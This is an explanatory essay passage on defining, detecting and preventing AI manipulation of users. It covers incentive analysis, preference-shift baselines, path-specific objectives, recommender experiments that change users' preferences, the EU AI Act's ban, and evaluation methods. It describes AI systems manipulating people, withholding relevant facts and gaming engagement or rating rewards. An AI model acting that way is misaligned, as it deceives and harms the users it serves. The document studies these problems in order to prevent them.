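A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so would increase the reward it gets in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If a path runs from the system's action through the user's state of mind to the reward, the system has an incentive to influence that state. For instance, a recommender's choice of posts may change a user's tastes, which affect how much he clicks later.

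Drawing this diagram doesn't require knowing what is good for the user, but it does require deciding how to separate his preferences from his beliefs. However, both of Tonya's chatbots may have an incentive to change her mind. An incentive also isn't sufficient for manipulation, since a system may never learn to act on it. It isn't necessary either, because a system with random settings could conceivably behave manipulatively by chance. Carroll and colleagues still think incentives matter for prevention, because they expect incentives to cause much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice.

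In their sense, a system has intent if it can be understood as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. One test is to change the consequences of an action and see whether the system adapts. Suppose a recommender shows alarming videos because they keep people watching. If engineers alter a simulation so that alarm makes people leave, and the recommender switches to soothing videos, it was probably choosing videos for their effect on viewers. A test for intent to influence could also flag the honest chatbot, which may well plan its answer so that Tonya believes the truth about rents. To distinguish this from a plan to mislead her, an observer has to know what she needed to hear.

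Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask users whether the system influenced them, but users may be wrong about how it works, and people tend to answer yes to that question. Researchers could instead measure how well people understand the system, but then the honest chatbot would count as covert too, because few of its users know how a language model produces an answer.

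Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. A chatbot that openly begs a user not to end the conversation is a problem for this view, just as the nagging teenager was for earlier accounts of hidden influence.

Carroll and colleagues cite a definition of harm: an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it. By this definition, the honest chatbot does not harm Tonya if she is better off without the job. To establish that, an observer has to know what would have happened otherwise and which outcome is better for her. Carroll and colleagues conclude that classifying influence as harmful, neutral or beneficial depends on values and will be politically contentious in realistic cases.

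Some researchers avoid this by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. But that definition would include a program that chooses the order of maths exercises, because the program is supposed to change what pupils believe.

### Choosing a baseline

An observer needs a baseline to measure harm or any other change. The simplest is the person's initial state. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, consider flagging any departure from the preferences a user had at the start, and call the idea very crude. This test would flag a news site that kept its readers well informed, and also the honest chatbot if Tonya's wish to take the job counts as one of her preferences.

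They add a baseline that allows for changes in people's preferences. Ideally, it would be how a user's preferences would develop if he could see all the available content and fully control how his preferences changed. Nobody has data on such a user, so they approximate his "natural" shift by simulating how preferences shift when a recommender picks items at random.

They tested the idea on simulated users who gradually adopted whatever preferences they expected to be easiest to satisfy. One recommender planned ahead to maximise engagement. A second was also rewarded for items users would have valued under their initial preferences, and under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The table gives the average total value of what each recommender led users to choose, measured by three standards.

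| Preferences used to judge the items | Engagement only | With the extra credit |
|---|---|---|
| Those the users had at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they had at the start | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random items | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The first recommender scored better when judged by the preferences it had helped to create, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by the preferences users started with. The second got about 30% less engagement but scored much better by the other two standards.

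Carroll and colleagues set up this simulation so that the planner would act on its incentive to change people, and they don't claim that every real setting is like that. Real users' preferences also depend on their beliefs about the world, which the simulation left out. The measure is deliberately cautious, so it penalises some changes that may be good.

The later paper on the four components raises a harder problem for this baseline, which is that people may drift towards something bad on their own. A user left alone might become more polarised, and a recommender that prevented this would count as interfering. It is also unclear whether "without the system" means a random feed, a feed with the newest posts first, a competitor's feed or no platform at all, and each gives a different baseline. Tonya would have taken the job if she hadn't asked a chatbot, so by this standard the honest chatbot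 and the silent one moved her equally far.

Max Harms proposed a related baseline in 2024, as Steven Byrnes explains in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. The proposal would penalize an AI system for making a person's values differ from what they would have been if the system had done nothing. Harms called this a stopgap. He said he couldn't formally distinguish counsel from manipulation, and he regretted that his proposal would discourage a system from talking about the history of philosophy.

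Byrnes objected that plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that the penalty applies only to changes in what people want for its own sake. A system could tell someone that a shop was shut, even though this would change their plan to go there. It couldn't tell them intense stories about the suffering of pigs to change how much they care about pigs, unless the stories were needed to counteract some other pressure. Byrnes then said he might have overstated his objection.

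With this restriction, the honest chatbot passes if Tonya wanted the job only as a means to other things. But the silent chatbot also passes, since it doesn't change her values and only gets her to act on them badly. An observer would also have to know which of her wants are intrinsic, which is as hard to tell with the job as it was with the 9:15 bus.

A different baseline is what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. A system counsels her if it moves her towards this conclusion and manipulates her if it moves her away. This classifies both chatbots correctly if, on reflection, Tonya would take the job once she knew about the free housing and would turn it down if there were none. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering but asks whether such reflection has a definite result, whether it might drive a person mad, and whether we would like what she concluded.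 Full-information theories of welfare faced much the same doubts. The baseline also ignores how the system moves her, so it would count Irving's guilt trips as counsel.

A reply under Byrnes's post describes a proposal that tries to avoid giving one future self all the authority. Roughly, a system may take an action only if the people Tonya might become, across all the actions it could take, would on the whole approve. Suppose an advertisement is so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants a world full of paperclips. The Tonya who sees it approves, but most of the other possible Tonyas never see it and are appalled when they learn what that world would be like, so the system doesn't show it to her.

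Someone still has to decide how much each possible self counts. Suppose one experience would raise Tonya's concern for cats by 1 unit, and no experience would lower it. If the selves who have had the experience have weight p and the others have weight 1 − p, the average change is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, or p. With equal weights, the system should aim for a change of half a unit. Pettigrew's method of weighing earlier and later selves left the same choice open.

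### Training a system not to aim at people's minds

Perhaps designers could avoid judging the change by giving systems no reason to cause it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call a part of the world, such as political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do damage by deliberately influencing it. They propose training a system only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through anything delicate. They calculate its reward as if the delicate part were in the state it would have been in if the system had taken some default action.

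Suppose a recommender can show a user one of two clips, and his mood is delicate. The angry clip is worth 3 to him now and puts him in a mood that raises the value of later clips from 10 to 15. The calm clip is worth 4 and leaves his mood unchanged. Under ordinary training, the angry clip scores 3 + 15 = 18 and the calm clip 4 + 10 = 14, so the recommender learns to show the angry clip. The proposed method ignores the change in mood, which lowers the angry clip's score to 3 + 10 = 13, so the recommender learns to show the calm clip.

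The test is whether a system gets credit for changing something delicate, and an honest chatbot can pass it. But somebody has to decide what counts as delicate. If Tonya's beliefs about rents count, the honest chatbot gets no credit for correcting them, but if they don't, the silent chatbot can earn its reward by leaving them incomplete.

Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that a system without an incentive to change people may still change them as a side effect. Their method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that undirected actions won't change it much, even if deliberate ones could. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them in many different ways. They say that proving stability is an open problem. Experiments also can't establish the quantities the method needs for effects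 more than one step ahead, so designers have to rely on a model of how the system affects people.

Byrnes has a different worry about systems that are indifferent to what people end up wanting. He wants advanced AI to explain new and unintuitive things, and he doubts it could do this well without caring whether people understood. Since beliefs and wants are hard to separate, a system that cares what people understand is already close to caring what they want.

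One reply to Byrnes is that a system could try to make people understand the evidence and arguments without trying to affect their conclusions. If someone fully understood an argument and rejected it out of prejudice, the system would not try to change their mind. This rule is attractive and resembles Klenk's idea that influencers should care whether their methods reveal reasons. But it doesn't determine which arguments to explain, so the silent chatbot could follow it by explaining the rents clearly.

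Another reply suggests checking whether the outcome depends on who is listening. By this test, a system that likes pink ponies is manipulating people if it persuades everyone to want them, including people who hate horses. Engineers could test Tonya's chatbots by simulating many versions of her. After talking to the honest chatbot, those who care about money would turn the job down and those who care only about the work would take it. But their choices would vary in the same way after talking to the silent chatbot, so the test wouldn't distinguish the two. It would also wrongly flag some good advice, such as a warning that a bridge is closed, because that advice leads everyone to the same conclusion.

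### Asking users how they want to change

Meta-preferences, or preferences about how one's own preferences should develop, seemed to separate Priya's recruiter from the poetry teacher. Carroll and colleagues describe a simple way for a platform to use them. Meta could ask people how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month and have its recommender take the answers into account. It could also ask them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed.

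This test measures what people say, and it would probably not count the honest chatbot as manipulative, since most people want to hear the truth about rents before they move. Carroll and colleagues note two problems. A platform that earns money from attention has a conflict of interest when its users want to spend less time there. It may also be wrong to respect some meta-preferences, such as a man's request for a feed that will keep him angry at his neighbours, in which case somebody has to decide which requests to refuse.

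Asking in advance also has limits when people don't know what they are agreeing to. A reply under Byrnes's post suggests that manipulation someone consents to is really guidance, therapy or coaching. Another reply points out that many people consent to therapy and later feel that the therapist manipulated them.

### When influence changes the score

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares several objectives for a system that can change the preferences by which people judge it. In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first, so showing him one scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on each one scores 100. If the system does nothing, he goes back to his original views.

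Suppose the system maximises Bob's satisfaction at each moment, and doing nothing scores 0 while he holds his original views. Over n steps, showing him conspiracy theories at every step scores −100 + 100(n − 1), or 100(n − 2). This is positive whenever n is more than 2, so under this objective the system should convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained for long-term engagement have an objective much like this one, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

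Shortening the horizon removes the system's reason to convert Bob, but the paper shows that it can create incentives for other kinds of influence. Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences also protects him if he starts out with his original views. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories permanently. The paper gives a similar example in which Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot may then encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them himself.

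They compare eight objectives, including one of their own that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each either leads to influence that seems undesirable or is too cautious to be practical. In many settings, the cautious ones permit only doing nothing, so an adviser who followed one would let Tonya sign the lease.

We also can't tell from the numbers whether the influence is bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that we can keep the mathematics of Bob's case and change the story so that the influence seems welcome. For example, Bob could be a boy who hates poetry until his teacher makes him read some. It may therefore be impossible to identify the correct objective from the formal description alone. Similarly, Armstrong and Mindermann found that a complete record of someone's choices doesn't determine what he wants. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic,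 because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

### Whether there is a line to find

Some alignment researchers suspect that no general boundary separates explanation from manipulation. A system explaining something complicated will simplify it, leave out details, and stress whatever helps the listener follow, and a skilful manipulator does the same. Requiring truthfulness doesn't distinguish the two, as the example of the broker with the accurate record of one fund showed. Even someone who tells the whole truth can choose what order to tell it in.

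The remaining test seems to be whether the listener understands the situation better at the end. But understanding is hard to measure, and rewarding a system for producing it teaches the system to aim at a state of mind in the listener, which is the kind of aim that worried people in the first place.

On this view, designers can still ban particular extreme practices, such as threats and subliminal messages, even though they can't define manipulation as a whole. They can also try to give a system goals close to people's own, so that it has less to gain from manipulating anyone.

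Critics reply that the failure of a few simple definitions doesn't prove that a better one is impossible. They also say that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. One critic would rather define explanation and permit only that, as a secure computer runs only programs on an approved list. But some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so a definition of explanation may rely on values that not everyone shares.

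A more modest suggestion is that a test might require knowing some of a person's values but not all of them. This seems right for Tonya. To see that the free housing was relevant, a chatbot has to know that she cares about money and time, but not whether she believes in God or what she thinks a good life is.

Byrnes argues that the problem lies in the ordinary concept of manipulation. He thinks people picture a free choice as starting with the chooser's own will, which nothing else causes. Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. We trace the act back to Bob's will and say that he manipulated Ahmed. But everyone's will has causes. Honest advice also causes a choice, and the better a system can predict how people will respond, the less sense it makes to say that they choose freely after honest advice but not after a lie.

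He adds that people often use "counsel" for influence they like and "manipulation" for influence they don't. Readers of *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, for example, presumably think they are learning something respectable. An AI system with a strong goal and a rule against manipulation might likewise shift people's views gradually while classifying everything it did as helpful counsel.

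Several replies try to defend the concept. According to one, we can describe deception without mentioning free will, as a case where somebody tells a person falsehoods or half-truths, her beliefs become less accurate, and she acts on them in a way that serves the speaker. This description fits Bob and Ahmed but not the broker, whose evidence made the saver's beliefs more accurate. Harms replies that a system can aim at a result in a well-defined sense, as a thermostat does, so we can still talk about what people want without assuming an uncaused will.

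Another reply accepts that there is no sharp line and proposes that people judge each case themselves. A user could tell an AI system not to do anything she would consider manipulative and to ask her about borderline cases. But a system with other goals might find forms of influence that she wouldn't recognise as manipulation at the time, though she would have been horrified to hear about them beforehand. So this proposal works best for a system that really puts her instructions first.

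Byrnes is looking for a concept precise enough to build into the motives of an extremely capable AI system. A regulator can use a less precise one, since a court can decide borderline cases one at a time.

### The European ban and Sunstein's right

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI systems. It combines several of the tests that philosophers have proposed separately:

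- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The honest chatbot passes because it uses no forbidden technique, although it changes Tonya's decision. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also place lawful persuasion outside the ban. The silent chatbot is harder to classify. Its silence may be deceptive, and Tonya would have decided differently if she had known about the housing. A court would have to decide whether missing a good job is a significant harm.

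The Act describes the techniques it bans as "manipulative" but gives no general definition of manipulation. Less depends on that word because the ban also requires harm. For example, the ban probably wouldn't apply to a chatbot that used subliminal messages to help people give up smoking, though this would be at least questionable under most philosophers' tests. Courts are used to judging injuries and financial losses, which a short list like Feinberg's would cover. They will find it harder to decide what someone must know for her decision to be informed, because that depends on what matters to her.

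Because the Act refers to the aim "or" the effect, a regulator doesn't always have to prve what a company was trying to do. Carroll and colleagues report that American law requires intention for market manipulation and that British law doesn't. They also report that courts often ask how a reasonable person would respond to an advertisement, which is less helpful when a company aims a personalised message at one individual at a particular time of day.

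Cass Sunstein supports a right not to be manipulated but worries that a general legal right would be vague and cover too much. He suggests starting with particular practices in which manipulation amounts to theft. A natural example is a subscription that takes one click to start and an hour on the telephone to cancel. A legislator who bans it has to assume only that people don't want to pay for things they have tried to stop buying. A right limited to such practices would not restrict honest advisers, but it also would not protect the lonely man, who was happy to pay the bowls club's modest subscription.

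### What a test of a language model could measure

A regulator would need evidence of what a chatbot does to people to enforce such rules against it. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers had no broadly accepted method for demonstrating manipulation by an AI system, even with access to the model. Some possible measurements require more assumptions about people's interests than others.

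Researchers could read the chatbot's conversations and count tactics such as flattery, threats and false claims. This measures the process. The honest chatbot would do well, and the silent one would too, unless the researchers knew about the housing.

The researchers could also let some people talk to the chatbot before making a decision, and compare their choices with those of people who didn't. This measures whether the chatbot changes decisions, which both of Tonya's chatbots do. To measure harm, the researchers have to know which decision was better. They can arrange this in an experiment, for instance by offering two funds and fixing the returns. A chatbot that moved people into the worse fund would then have harmed them, on the safe assumption that they wanted the money. Outside the laboratory, users ask about jobs and marriages, where researchers can't fix the outcomes in advance.

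Another weakness of human ratings is that a person whom the chatbot has manipulated will rate it too generously. Developers often train language models to produce answers that people rate highly, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may reward an authoritative tone even when the answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues suggest asking somebody who took no part in the conversation to rate the chatbot instead. That person can notice that a chatbot flattered or frightened Tonya, but would have to know about the housing and about Tonya to notice what it left out.
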